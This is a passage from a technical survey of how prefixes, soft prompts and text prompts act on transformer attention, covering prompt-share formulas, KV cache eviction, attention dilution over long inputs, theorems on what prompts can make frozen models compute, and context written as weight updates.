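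He, Ma and colleagues published this formula in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021), three years before *Mixture of Experts Meets Prompt-Based Continual Learning*. They train the keys and values directly, without $W_K$ and $W_V$, but the experts are constant in both versions. They write the share as $\lambda(x)$, a function of the query token, although its definition also includes the keys of the content.

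He et al. used the formula to compare a prefix with an adapter, a small trained network inside a frozen model. An adapter multiplies a vector by a narrow matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector. In a prefix, the keys act as the narrow matrix, the softmax as the nonlinear function and the values as the second matrix. The main difference is that an adapter adds its full result to the original vector, whereas a prefix replaces part of the original output. In this view, a prefix of 20 positions is a network with 20 hidden units, not a set of experts. The adapter and mixture-of-experts descriptions are two ways of writing the same formula, so measuring head outputs could not favour one over the other.

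Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RelayAttention for Efficient Large Language Model Serving with Long System Prompts*, derived the same split for a practical purpose. A system prompt is a text that a service places before every user's message, and ordinary software reads its keys and values from memory again for each request. Zhu and colleagues process the system prompt once for a whole batch of requests, process the rest of each request separately, and combine the two outputs exactly. With the Llama2-7B model and a chatbot workload, this let a serving system sustain up to 2.2 times as many requests. Their code computes the share as

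$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\log Z_i^c - \log Z_i^p)}$$

The logarithm of each sum therefore acts as a single score for its group. One gate divides the weight between prompt and content, and a further gate in each group divides that group's share among its tokens. The gates at both levels depend on the input, as in Jordan and Jacobs's trees but unlike in the multi-head hierarchy of Nguyen and colleagues.

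### Adding and removing one token

With a single prompt expert, $m_i$ is just its value, $v_p$, and the change in the head output is

$$\tilde h_i - h_i = \lambda_i\,(v_p - h_i)$$

A prompt token thus affects a head's output only if it has some weight and its value differs from what the head already produces. A prompt token with little weight also gets a weak training signal through that head because, if the score stays fixed, a small change in $v_p$ changes the head output by $\lambda_i$ times that amount.

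Return to the head that assigns scores of 2, 1 and 0 to three content tokens and produces $(0.755, 0.335)$. A prompt token with a score of 2 adds 7.389 to the softmax denominator, which rises from 11.107 to 18.496. Its share is $\lambda = 7.389/18.496 \approx 0.40$, and the content weights fall from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.399, 0.147 and 0.054. The result depends on the value:

| Value of the prompt token | Prompt share | Weighted value | Change in the output | New head output |
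|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0.40 | (0, 0.799) | (−0.302, 0.665) | (0.454, 1.000) |
| (0.755, 0.335) | 0.40 | (0.302, 0.134) | (0, 0) | (0.755, 0.335) |
| (0, 0) | 0.40 | (0, 0) | (−0.302, −0.134) | (0.454, 0.201) |

A plot of the attention weights would look the same in every row, but the effect on the output depends on the added token's value. A value of $(0,2)$ moves the output a long way, a value equal to the old output leaves it unchanged, and a value of zero shrinks it to 60% of its length. Attention sinks in trained models come close to the zero-value case. The shrunken output lies outside the triangle formed by the three content values, so no scores on the content tokens alone could have produced it.

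The weighted value, $\lambda_i v_p$, also predicts the effect poorly. It is fairly large in the second row, where the effect is zero, and zero in the third row, where there is an effect. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) also distinguishes a token's direct contribution from the effect of deleting it, and notes that the two can rank tokens differently.

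That paper belongs to a line of research on which tokens a model can forget. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the text. For 128,000 tokens, the cache of the small model Phi-3-mini takes about 48 gigabytes, compared with about 7 for the model's weights, according to Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*. Deleting tokens saves memory, so researchers needed a formula for the damage. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, derived it for one token. In the present notation, the change on removing the prompt token is

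$$h_i - \tilde h_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{1-\lambda_i}\,(\tilde h_i - v_p)$$

This is the earlier change in reverse. The factor is larger (0.665 instead of 0.399 in the example) because $\tilde h_i$ already includes part of $v_p$ and is therefore closer to it.

Removing a token differs from setting its value to zero. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) distinguishes gates outside the softmax, which scale down a token's value and leave the other tokens' weights unchanged, from gates inside it, which redistribute the lost weight to the remaining tokens. If the prompt token in the example has the value $(0,2)$, deleting it restores the head's output to $(0.755, 0.335)$. Zeroing its value gives $(0.454, 0.201)$, because the token still takes 40% of the weight. An experiment that zeroes the prompt's values therefore doesn't measure the effect of removing the prompt.

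Published results differ on how much the value matters in practice. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, argue from the removal formula that attention weights alone can't show a token's importance. Goel and colleagues added the value term to H2O, a method that ranks tokens by the attention they have accumulated, and reported an improvement of more than 30% on LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts. But in the experiments of Bilal and colleagues, the value term was only a minor refinement, and the choice of queries mattered much more. With room for 128 tokens in the cache of a Mistral model, the average LongBench score rose from 35.87 to 39.81 when they used queries from a trial answer instead of the end of the prompt. A token has a separate $\lambda_i$ and a separate effect at every position, so its effect at one position may be a poor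 guide to its effect at another.

Most prompts have many tokens, and their effects can cancel. Suppose that two prompt tokens have equal weights, and that their values lie at the same distance from $h_i$ in opposite directions. Either one alone would move the output, but together they leave it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues give the exact change on removing a set $J$ of tokens with weights $a_{ij}$:

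$$\frac{\sum_{j \in J} a_{ij}\,(\tilde h_i - v_j)}{1 - \sum_{j \in J} a_{ij}}$$

Finding the set of tokens of a given size whose removal changes the output least is NP-hard, so no fast general solution is known. However, removing the tokens with the smallest individual effects works well as a shortcut. Tests on three language models compared this shortcut with the best choice, using subsets of tokens small enough to search completely. The median change was at most 1.16 times the minimum. These subsets contained only tokens with little weight, so the result is weak evidence about prompt tokens with a large weight.

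### From one head to the whole model

The formulas for adding and removing a token hold for one head when its other queries, keys and values stay the same. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. It computes each head's change from the full model's queries, keys and values, multiplies it by the head's block of the output projection, and sums the results across heads to get the change in the residual stream. Changes from different heads can reinforce or offset one another.

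In the first layer, the assumption holds if the prompt does not alter the content tokens' position encodings. From the second layer on, the content tokens have already absorbed something from the prompt. Let $h_i^0$ be the output of the same head when the model runs without any prompt. The total change then has two parts:

$$\tilde h_i - h_i^0 = \lambda_i\,(m_i - h_i) + (h_i - h_i^0)$$

Here, $h_i$ is the average over the content tokens as they enter the layer in the run with the prompt. The term with $\lambda_i$ comes from attending to the prompt in this layer. The remainder comes from changes the prompt caused in earlier layers. The prompt can therefore change a head's output even when the head's prompt share is zero, and a small share in a late layer does not show that the prompt has little influence there.

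### Soft prompts

A soft prompt has less freedom than a prefix because one trained vector supplies both its key and its value in the first layer. In the original transformer, each position gives each of eight heads a key and a value of 64 numbers each, or 1,024 numbers in total. A prefix position has two vectors of 512 numbers and can in general produce any combination of these keys and values, but a soft prompt position has only one such vector. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a prefix with one vector for both roles and describes this constraint as a competition between attracting attention and setting the direction of the output.

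The vectors in a soft prompt also produce queries, so each prompt position has its own head output. In an appendix to *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning*, Le and colleagues show that a soft prompt therefore adds new mixtures as well as new experts. With 1,000 content tokens, 20 prompt vectors and no mask, a head has 1,020 mixtures over the same 1,020 experts, which gives 1,040,400 scores. The 1,000,000 scores that pair two content tokens are quadratic in the input. Another 20,000 pair a content query with a prompt key, and 20,000 pair a prompt query with a content key; all of these are linear in the input. The remaining 400 pair two prompt vectors and are constant.

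The theory in *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning* covers only the mixtures at content positions, but the new mixtures at the prompt positions matter in deeper models. Their outputs enter the residual stream there, and the next layer computes keys and values from it. Without a mask, the prompt positions take in content in the first layer, so they are no longer constant experts from the second layer on.

With the visual prompts that Le and colleagues analyse in *Revisit Visual Prompt Tuning*, the model discards what it computes at the prompt positions in each layer and inserts new trained vectors for the next. The prompt experts therefore stay constant across inputs, and the software can skip the new mixtures at those positions because nothing uses them. In effect, these prompts are a prefix that uses one vector for both key and value.

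### Text prompts

The tokens of a text prompt or soft prompt at the start of a causal model's input are constant experts in every layer, because their keys and values do not depend on the text that follows. Zhu and colleagues use this to compute a system prompt's keys and values before any request arrives.

Training can set the vectors of a prefix separately in each layer, whereas choosing the words of a text prompt fixes its keys and values in all layers at once.

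A prompt of 500 tokens moves the first content token from position 1 to position 501, and Zhu and colleagues apply this offset to the content so that the model encodes its positions correctly. With rotary encoding, scores depend on the distance between tokens, so the offset leaves the scores between content tokens unchanged. With encodings that the model adds to the embeddings, the offset alters the content vectors, so $h_i$ is not quite what the head would have produced without the prompt, even in the first layer.

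An instruction placed after the content cannot change how the model processes that content. If a user pastes in a contract and then asks for a list of its dates, the causal mask gives the request no weight at any position in the contract, so $\lambda_i = 0$ there in every layer. The request can influence only its own positions and the answer. But its tokens can attend to the contract, so beyond the first layer their keys and values depend on what the contract contains. Had the request come first, its experts would have been the same for any contract, but it could have changed how the model represented every word of the contract.

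| Prompt | Layers in which its experts are constant | Adds new mixtures | Content positions can attend to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | All | No | Yes |
| Soft prompt or text before the content, causal mask | All | Yes | Yes |
| Text after the content, causal mask | First only | Yes | No |
| Soft prompt or text, no mask | First only | Yes | Yes |

The effect of a constant expert can still vary with the input, because $\lambda_i$ and $h_i$ both do. There are theorems on how far having a constant expert restricts what a prefix can compute.

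### Longer inputs

Every content token adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, so a longer text lowers the prompt share unless the scores change. Let $\bar e_c$ and $\bar e_p$ be the average exponentiated scores of the content tokens and the prompt tokens. Then

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{N}{L} \cdot \dfrac{\bar e_c}{\bar e_p}}$$

In the three-token example, the prompt token had a share of 0.40. With the same mix of scores, the share falls to 0.062 if the content is ten times as long, and to 0.0066 if the content has 300 tokens. To keep a share of 0.40 among 300 tokens, the prompt token's score would have to rise by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, from 2 to 6.6. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states the general rule that a token's lead over the irrelevant tokens must grow in proportion to $\log N$ to hold a fixed attention weight. A longer text also makes it more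 likely that some irrelevant token gets a high score by chance.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that the weights must eventually spread out if the scores are bounded, and that they are bounded in transformers with a finite vocabulary. For a prompt of $L$ tokens, the same reasoning gives

$$\lambda_i \le \frac{L\, e^{R}}{L\, e^{R} + N}$$

where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. The theorem is about the limit, and the limit may be far away. With $R = 10$, a single prompt token could hold half the weight against 22,026 content tokens. With $R = 20$, it could do so against 485 million. Whether dilution matters at ordinary lengths therefore depends on the scores that trained heads actually assign.

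*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the share of attention on the system prompt in 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B. If attention were uniform, this share would fall smoothly with every new token. In the one head plotted, it stayed nearly constant while the model was writing an answer and dropped sharply between turns. Either the system prompt scored high enough against the queries during an answer to offset the extra tokens, or the model's own new tokens received little weight. Length alone does not explain this pattern, although one head is a small sample. Because attention weights sum to one, the average share per turn must fall as turns are added, but an individual turn or a system prompt can keep its share if its scores rise. The algebra therefore does not support the claim in *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue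 Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) that falling attention to any single earlier turn is inevitable.

Some remedies change the softmax. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes multiplying all scores by $s \log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $s$ is a scaling factor. Suppose that one token scores $\delta$ higher than all the others, which are tied. Its weight becomes

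$$\frac{n^{s\delta}}{n^{s\delta} + n - 1}$$

As the text grows, this approaches one if $s\delta > 1$ and zero if $s\delta < 1$. So the change preserves the attention on tokens with a clear lead, whether or not they are in the prompt.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), which studies retrieval from collections of up to a million tokens, considers this rescaling and two alternatives. One adds a learned constant to the denominator, so that a head without any high scores produces a small output. In mixture-of-experts terms, the constant is a prompt expert with a fixed score and a value of zero, and it lowers every other token's share. The other selects a shortlist of documents before the softmax, which reduces $N$ itself.

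Wang and colleagues take the prompt out of the competition altogether. They argue that the shared denominator is the main reason why prefixes work poorly in current language models: a prefix that is long relative to the input crowds it out, and one that is short relative to the input has little effect. (The denominator they print for the share leaves out the content tokens, which would make the share always one, but their argument needs the full version.) They did find that longer prefixes changed a model's attention patterns more. The algebra implies the trade-off only when scores stay about the same, however, and training can raise the scores of a short prefix. Their alternative replaces the weighted average with a plain sum,

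$$\tilde h_i = h_i + M^\top \varphi(q_i)$$

where $M$ is a trained matrix and $\varphi$ a fixed nonlinear function. The added term takes no weight from the content and does not shrink as the text gets longer. It is also no longer an expert under the head's gate, and has the same additive form as an adapter.

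## Theorems on what prompts can make a frozen model compute

The formula for the prompt share describes what a given prefix does to one head, but not which functions a frozen model can compute with a freely chosen prefix. Theorems on this question reach different conclusions, but they are compatible because they make different assumptions about the model's weights and about which tokens the answer depends on. Some show that a prompt can only shift the output of an attention layer, while others show that a single head can approximate any continuous function with the right prompt.

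### What a prefix cannot change within one layer

A prefix multiplies the weights of all the content tokens by the same factor, $1-\lambda_i$. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, concluded that it therefore cannot change how a head divides its attention among them. For two content tokens $j$ and $\ell$, the weights with the prefix have the same denominator, which cancels:

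$$\frac{\tilde a_{ij}}{\tilde a_{i\ell}} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})\,/\,(Z_i^c + Z_i^p)}{\exp(s_{i\ell})\,/\,(Z_i^c + Z_i^p)} = \exp(s_{ij} - s_{i\ell}) = \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{i\ell}}$$

In their example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad" among the content tokens, no prefix can change that, but fine-tuning the model's weights can. If training changes $W_Q^\top W_K$ by a matrix $\Delta$, the ratio of token $i$'s attention weights on tokens $j$ and $\ell$ is multiplied by $\exp\big(x_i^\top \Delta\,(x_j - x_\ell)/\sqrt{d_k}\big)$. This factor can favour different tokens for different queries.

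The proof assumes that the same content vectors enter the layer with and without the prefix, as they do in the first layer. Petrov and colleagues compared the two cases for one first-layer head of the language model LLaMA. With the prefix, the weights on the content tokens, rescaled to sum to one, matched the weights without it. This confirms that their formulas describe the software correctly, though the proof had already established the ratio.

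They also concluded that a one-vector prefix can only bias the layer's output in a constant direction. This holds for the vector that the prefix adds, $\lambda_i v_p$, which always points along $v_p$, but the total change, $\lambda_i(v_p - h_i)$, also depends on the old output $h_i$. In the earlier example with $v_p = (0,2)$, the total change points along $(-0.755, 1.665)$ at one position and along $(-0.335, 1.090)$ at another.

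With several prefix vectors, even the direction of the added term varies with the query. The term becomes $\lambda_i m_i$, where $m_i$ is an average of the prefix values with query-dependent weights. If the prefix has $L$ vectors, $m_i$ lies in a subspace of at most $L$ dimensions. In a head with 64-dimensional values, 64 linearly independent prefix values span the whole space, so the subspace no longer restricts the output.

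A trained prefix may not use this freedom. Petrov and colleagues trained a prefix of ten vectors for GPT-2 on an emotion classification dataset. They found that the way the last input token divided its attention among the vectors barely changed from text to text, so the ten vectors acted much like one. They suspect the cause is competition between each vector's roles as key and value, which also constrains soft prompts. This result comes from one prefix trained for one task, so it is weak evidence about prefixes in general.

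### What a prefix could and could not teach small models

To test how these limits affect learning, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and then tried to adapt them. The simplest, with one layer and one head, learned to sort ten digits into ascending order and got 91% of the sequences entirely right. They trained the others on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every number and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so before adaptation these models had an accuracy of roughly 25% on each.

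| Model | Pre-trained on | New target | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | Ascending sort | Descending sort | Fine-tuning all weights | 85% |
| 1 layer, 1 head | Ascending sort | Descending sort | Prefix of 1 vector | 0% |
| 1 layer, 4 heads | Four tasks | Any one of the four | Prefix of 1 vector | 90–98% |
| 40 layers, 4 heads | Four tasks | Ascending sort, then add one | Prefix of 12 vectors | 93% |
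| 40 layers, 4 heads | Four tasks | Double histogram | Prefix of 12 vectors | 1% |
| 4 layers, 4 heads | Four tasks | Double histogram | LoRA, same number of parameters | 92% |

The double histogram task replaces each number with how often it occurs, so 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding trained low-rank matrices to its frozen weights.

The prefixes could select a skill or combine two, but could not teach the models to sort in the opposite order or to count. In the sorting model, the head had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and a prefix cannot reverse that order. In the one-layer model with four tasks, different heads had learned to start with the largest numbers, start with the smallest or go through the input in order. Petrov and colleagues suggest that such a model works on all four tasks in parallel, and that the prefix's bias selects which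 result the feed-forward layer uses. Consistent with this, the attention layer's outputs formed separate clusters for the four prefixes, whereas without a prefix they did not indicate which task the model would do.

The failure on the double histogram is harder to interpret. The ratio theorem does not rule out success in a model with many layers, and a suitable prefix may exist even though training did not find one. LoRA changed only the feed-forward weights in this experiment, so the query and key matrices stayed frozen, as they do with a prefix. Any new attention patterns therefore came from changes to later layers' inputs, which a prefix can also change. LoRA learned the task and a prefix with the same number of parameters did not, but frozen attention matrices can't be the whole reason. Petrov and colleagues left open whether their limits apply to large pre-trained models.

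### How depth loosens the limit

A bias added in one layer changes the queries and keys of the next. Suppose, as Petrov and colleagues do, that the outputs of one head go straight into the next attention layer, without residual connections, normalisation or a feed-forward layer. Write $M$ for the second layer's $W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt{d_k}$. Substituting $\tilde h_i = (1-\lambda_i)h_i + \lambda_i v_p$ into the score gives four terms:

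$$\tilde s_{ij} = (1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\, h_i^\top M h_j + (1-\lambda_i)\lambda_j\, h_i^\top M v_p + \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\, v_p^\top M h_j + \lambda_i\lambda_j\, v_p^\top M v_p$$

If the prompt share is the same at every position, the second and fourth terms are equal for all $j$ and cancel in the softmax. The third term remains and raises the score of any token whose vector matches the prefix. For example, with original scores of 2, 1 and 0, a prompt share of 0.4, and values of 0, 0 and 10 for $v_p^\top M h_j$, the new scores are 0.72, 0.36 and 2.40. The third token's weight rises from 0.09, the lowest of the three, to 0.76, the highest.

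In this simple case, the prefix raises a token's score equally for every query. It cannot make one position attend more to token 1 and another attend more to token 2, except by scaling down existing differences. Fine-tuning can do this because it changes $M$. More complicated effects are possible when prompt shares vary between positions or when the model has feed-forward layers, as real models do.

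### Prompts as universal approximators

A family of functions is a universal approximator if it can come as close as desired to every function in some large class. Here, the family consists of the functions that one frozen model can compute with different prompts.

Petrov and colleagues built a small model by hand with a vocabulary of four tokens. There are $4^4 = 256$ ways to assign a reply to each input token, but a prompt of one text token can select at most four of them. A single soft prompt vector can select any of the 256 by storing the replies as a table. Suppose inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 should produce replies 3, 1, 4 and 2. Coding reply $r$ as $(r-1)/4$ gives the prompt $(0.5, 0, 0.75, 0.25)$. If the input is token 3, one head copies the prompt and another adds $(0,0,1,0)$. Subtracting 1 from each entry and setting negative numbers to zero leaves only 0.75, the code for reply 4. The model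 can follow any such table without changing its attention pattern, but only because Petrov and colleagues designed its weights to read the table.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved a far more general result. For any desired precision, there is a single transformer that, given the right prompt, can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function whose output changes no faster than a fixed limit (a Lipschitz function). However, this transformer stores the possible functions in its weights and needs more layers for greater precision.

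A follow-up, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), puts the function in the prefix instead. Each prefix vector contains a sample point $p_k$ and the target function's value there, $f(p_k)$. The head then computes

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_k \exp(\kappa\, x \cdot p_k)\, f(p_k)}{\sum_k \exp(\kappa\, x \cdot p_k)}$$

where $x$ and all the $p_k$ have length 1. This is kernel smoothing, with the prefix as the data. Increasing $\kappa$ gives nearby sample points more of the weight, and adding sample points fills the gaps between them. In mixture-of-experts terms, the experts are all constants, so the output depends on the input only through the gate.

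The construction also drives the input token's score for itself towards $-\infty$, so the prompt share approaches 1. The ratio theorem still holds, but it does not limit the result because almost no weight is left to divide among the content. One head can approximate any continuous function of one token in this way. *Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025) gives a version with three attention layers for functions of a whole sequence.

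The proof requires a very long prefix. For precision $\varepsilon$ and inputs on an $m$-dimensional sphere, it guarantees success with a length of order $\varepsilon^{-10-14m-4m^2}$. With $m = 8$, halving the error multiplies this length by $2^{378}$, or about $10^{114}$. In ordinary training, the number of parameters typically grows as $\varepsilon^{-m}$, so halving the error in the same example multiplies it by 256. Petrov notes that a better proof might require far fewer prefix vectors.

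These constructions all need specially chosen weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed that requirement for a network with one attention head and random, untrained weights. For almost any such weights, they solve linear equations to find prompt vectors that make the scores match those of a Gaussian kernel. The error with $n$ prompt vectors is at most of order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the inputs and $\alpha$ measures the function's smoothness. With $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 2$, a prompt 100 times as long reduces this bound by a factor of about 10. The vectors may also have to get longer as their number grows.

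In Hsu and Lai's network, the prompt contains all the information about the target function, and the frozen weights only need to be varied enough for the equations to have a solution. Universality is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything, or that pre-trained experts are a knowledge base that prompts add to.

### Limits that hold for any prompt length

Wang and colleagues also proved that a single layer, under some assumptions about its weights, cannot memorise certain input-output pairs, however long the prompt is. This is consistent with the universality of a single head, which concerns functions of the query token. The limit appears when two texts differ earlier but end in the same token, so that the query is the same.

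This follows from the formula for the prompt share. With the same query, the prompt's average $m$ is the same for both texts. The prompt can only move each head output straight towards $m$, so $m$ must lie on both of the lines that run from an original output through its desired output. For example, if the outputs without a prompt are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the desired outputs are $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,2,0)$, the two lines never meet, so no prompt can produce both desired outputs. This argument would not apply to a prompt expert that varies with the content.

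*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) extends the limit to layers with several heads, assuming that the vectors are long enough relative to the number of heads and that the feed-forward weights are small. It also uses a counting argument to prove limits for transformers of any depth. Similar prompts have similar effects, so prompts of a given length can produce only a limited number of distinguishable results. That number grows exponentially with the length of the prompt, just as the number of possible lists of answers grows exponentially with the length of the list. At a fixed precision, the number of arbitrary input-output pairs that a prompt can make a model memorise therefore grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

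They also proved a cap on how many pairs a model can memorize, however long the prompt is, and present it as a formal explanation of why models do worse with long contexts. The cap seems far too high to explain this. Ignoring a small constant, it is at least $(2K\rho)^d$, where $K$ limits how strongly the model can amplify a change in its input, $\rho$ is the maximum length of a token vector and $d$ is its number of components. With $K = 1$, $\rho = 30$ and $d = 768$, this is more than $10^{1300}$ pairs. The theorem shows that memory is finite, but failures at ordinary prompt lengths need another explanation.

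Meyer and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier universality proof by Hu and colleagues. They calculate that its construction would need a prompt of size $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorise two pairs.

*Ask, and it shall be given* proves that text prompting is Turing-complete: one transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that text prompts of polynomial length cannot make a fixed transformer solve every task. As the prompt gets longer, the outputs for two chosen queries become more alike, so the model can't be accurate on both. The Turing-completeness result uses a transformer constructed for the purpose and does not limit the prompt to polynomial length.

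| Source | Frozen model | What the prompt requires or achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Constructed; layers grow as $T\varepsilon^{-m}$ for $T$ tokens | Fixed length for all functions |
| Petrov and colleagues | Constructed; size independent of precision | Length of order $\varepsilon^{-10-14m-4m^2}$ is enough |
| Hsu and Lai | One attention layer, random weights | $n$ vectors for an error of order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ |
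| *Ask, and it shall be given* | Constructed; one finite size | A suitable prompt for each computable function |
| Meyer and colleagues | Any | Memorised pairs at most proportional to length |
| *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* | Any | Polynomial length not enough for all tasks |

Petrov and colleagues drew opposite conclusions about safety from their two papers. The first suggests that prompts may be unable to give a model new harmful behaviours, in which case a successful adversarial prompt reveals a skill that safety training has only masked. The second warns that preventing undesirable behaviour may be impossible, because for any function, some prompt could make the model compute it. Neither conclusion is well established for deployed models, since the first relies on toy experiments and the second on constructed weights.

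### Context as a change of weights

A prompt's effect can also be written as a change to the feed-forward layer. Let $r$ be the vector that enters this layer at one position without the prompt, $r_P$ the vector with the prompt, and $W$ the layer's first weight matrix. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, define the update

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(r_P - r)\,r^\top}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

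Multiplying by $r$ gives $(W + \Delta W)\,r = W r + W(r_P - r) = W r_P$, so the changed layer without the prompt computes the same thing as the original layer with it. The update is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one. Dherin and colleagues prove that, of all the updates that work, it has the smallest sum of squared entries. If the model also adds $r$ to the layer's result, as transformers do, an additional bias has to supply the difference $r_P - r$.

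In the earlier example, a prompt token with the value $(0,2)$ moved a head output from $(0.755, 0.335)$ to $(0.454, 1.000)$. If these vectors enter the feed-forward layer directly and $W$ is the identity matrix, the updated matrix is

$$W + \Delta W = \begin{bmatrix} 0.666 & -0.148 \\ 0.736 & 1.326 \end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplying it by $(0.755, 0.335)$ gives $(0.454, 1.000)$. At another position, $r$ and $r_P$ are different and so is the matrix.

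In follow-up work, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to every token position and every layer. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends it to the designs of Gemma, Llama and other current models. In a layer with a sparse mixture of experts, the paper's method changes the output weights of every active expert.

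Goldwaser and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 3. They removed a prompt that asked for a weather forecast for Mars and recomputed the weights before each new token. At 32-bit precision, all of the changed model's tokens matched the original's. At 16-bit precision, 87.5% matched, and a more stable version of the update raised this to 100%.

Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the model never computes it. They also write the updates from successive prompt tokens as steps of gradient descent, the usual method for training networks. But they acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can take this form. Their identity also holds even for untrained weights, so the form alone does not show that a model learns from its prompt.

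Their experiments provide some evidence that it does. In a transformer trained on linear regression, they compared the implicit updates with actual fine-tuning on the same examples. Both kinds of update reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. This result was not guaranteed, because it depends on what the model has learned, but it comes from a simple task.

### Several exact descriptions of one computation

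The weight update gives exactly the same outputs as the original computation, as do the adapter and mixture-of-experts descriptions of a prefix, so measuring outputs cannot show which description is the true mechanism. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight updates would work, and they chose among them for simplicity and numerical stability. They caution that the transformer does not necessarily run such a learning algorithm just because context can be written as a weight update.

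The descriptions still differ in whether the model computes the quantities they refer to. A standard implementation of attention computes the scores, gate weights and values during an ordinary run, so an experimenter can change one of them and observe the result. The implicit update depends on the difference between a run with the prompt and a run without it, and neither run computes it.

A prefix vector also keeps its value for every query, and one set of parameters gives the exact output each time, whereas the implicit update has to be recomputed for each query. Dherin and colleagues tried to replace the per-query updates with a single fixed one, fitted on up to 100 queries in a one-layer regression model. With more queries, it became a good but inexact approximation on new ones. Storing a prompt as a permanent weight change therefore introduces an approximation error, which storing its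 keys and values avoids.

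## Statistical theory of recovering prompts from data

Universality theorems concern the functions that some prompt could produce. Training has to find a suitable prompt from a limited number of examples, and the mixture-of-experts form lets researchers study how many it needs. Several of the researchers who developed this form have proved that the number depends on how a prefix's keys relate to its values. Their proofs rely on an ambiguity in prompts, which a short calculation can demonstrate. The same ambiguity undermines some of their other theorems.

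### The regression problem

In *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning*, Le and colleagues turn prompt training into a regression problem. They consider one number in the output of one head at one position. A true prefix of $L$ vectors, which the observer does not know, helps to produce this number, and the observer sees it with random noise $\varepsilon$ added:

$$Y = g(X) + \varepsilon, \qquad g(X) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j(X)} f_j(X) + \sum_{j=1}^{L} e^{(B p_j^K)\cdot x + b_j}\; C p_j^V}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j(X)} + \sum_{j=1}^{L} e^{(B p_j^K)\cdot x + b_j}}$$

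Apart from the biases $b_j$, this is the formula for a head output with a prefix. Here $x$ is the vector at the query position, $B$ stands for $W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt{d_k}$, and $C$ is one row of $W_V$, so $f_j(X)$ and $C p_j^V$ are single numbers. Each bias $b_j$ shifts the score of one prompt expert by the same amount for every input.

Because the model is frozen, the observer knows $B$, $C$ and everything about the token experts, but not the prompt's keys, values and biases. The observer has $n$ independent examples of $X$ and $Y$, with Gaussian noise of constant variance, and chooses the prompt that minimizes the sum of squared errors. Nobody knows in advance how many prompt vectors a task needs, so Le and colleagues let the observer fit more prompt experts than the true prefix has.

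### Two kinds of error

One can judge the fitted prompt by its predictions or by how close its vectors are to the true ones. Predictions improve quickly with more data. *Mixture of Experts Meets Prompt-Based Continual Learning* proves that, with $n$ examples, the typical difference between the fitted and true functions is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. Going from 10,000 to a million examples reduces this bound by a factor of about 8. The proof is for a modified gate but applies equally to the ordinary one. It mainly requires bounded inputs and parameters, and experts that change smoothly with their parameters.

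Measuring how close the vectors are is harder because the fitted prompt has more experts than the true one. Le and colleagues use a Voronoi loss, which assigns each fitted expert to the nearest true expert. For each true expert, the loss compares its weight, $e^{b}$, with the total weight of the fitted experts assigned to it. It then adds the distances between the fitted and true keys and values, each raised to a power $r$ and multiplied by the fitted expert's weight. For example, suppose two fitted experts, each with a weight of 0.5, are assigned to a true expert with a weight of 1, and both have the right key but a value 0.1 away from the true one. The fitted weights add up to the true weight, so the loss is $0.5 \times 0.1^r + 0.5 \times 0.1^r = 0.1^r$.

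A prompt with a small Voronoi loss predicts well, but the converse can fail. To prove that recovery is fast, one has to show that any error in the parameters causes a large enough error in the predictions. The fast prediction rate then also applies to the parameters.

### Splitting one expert into two

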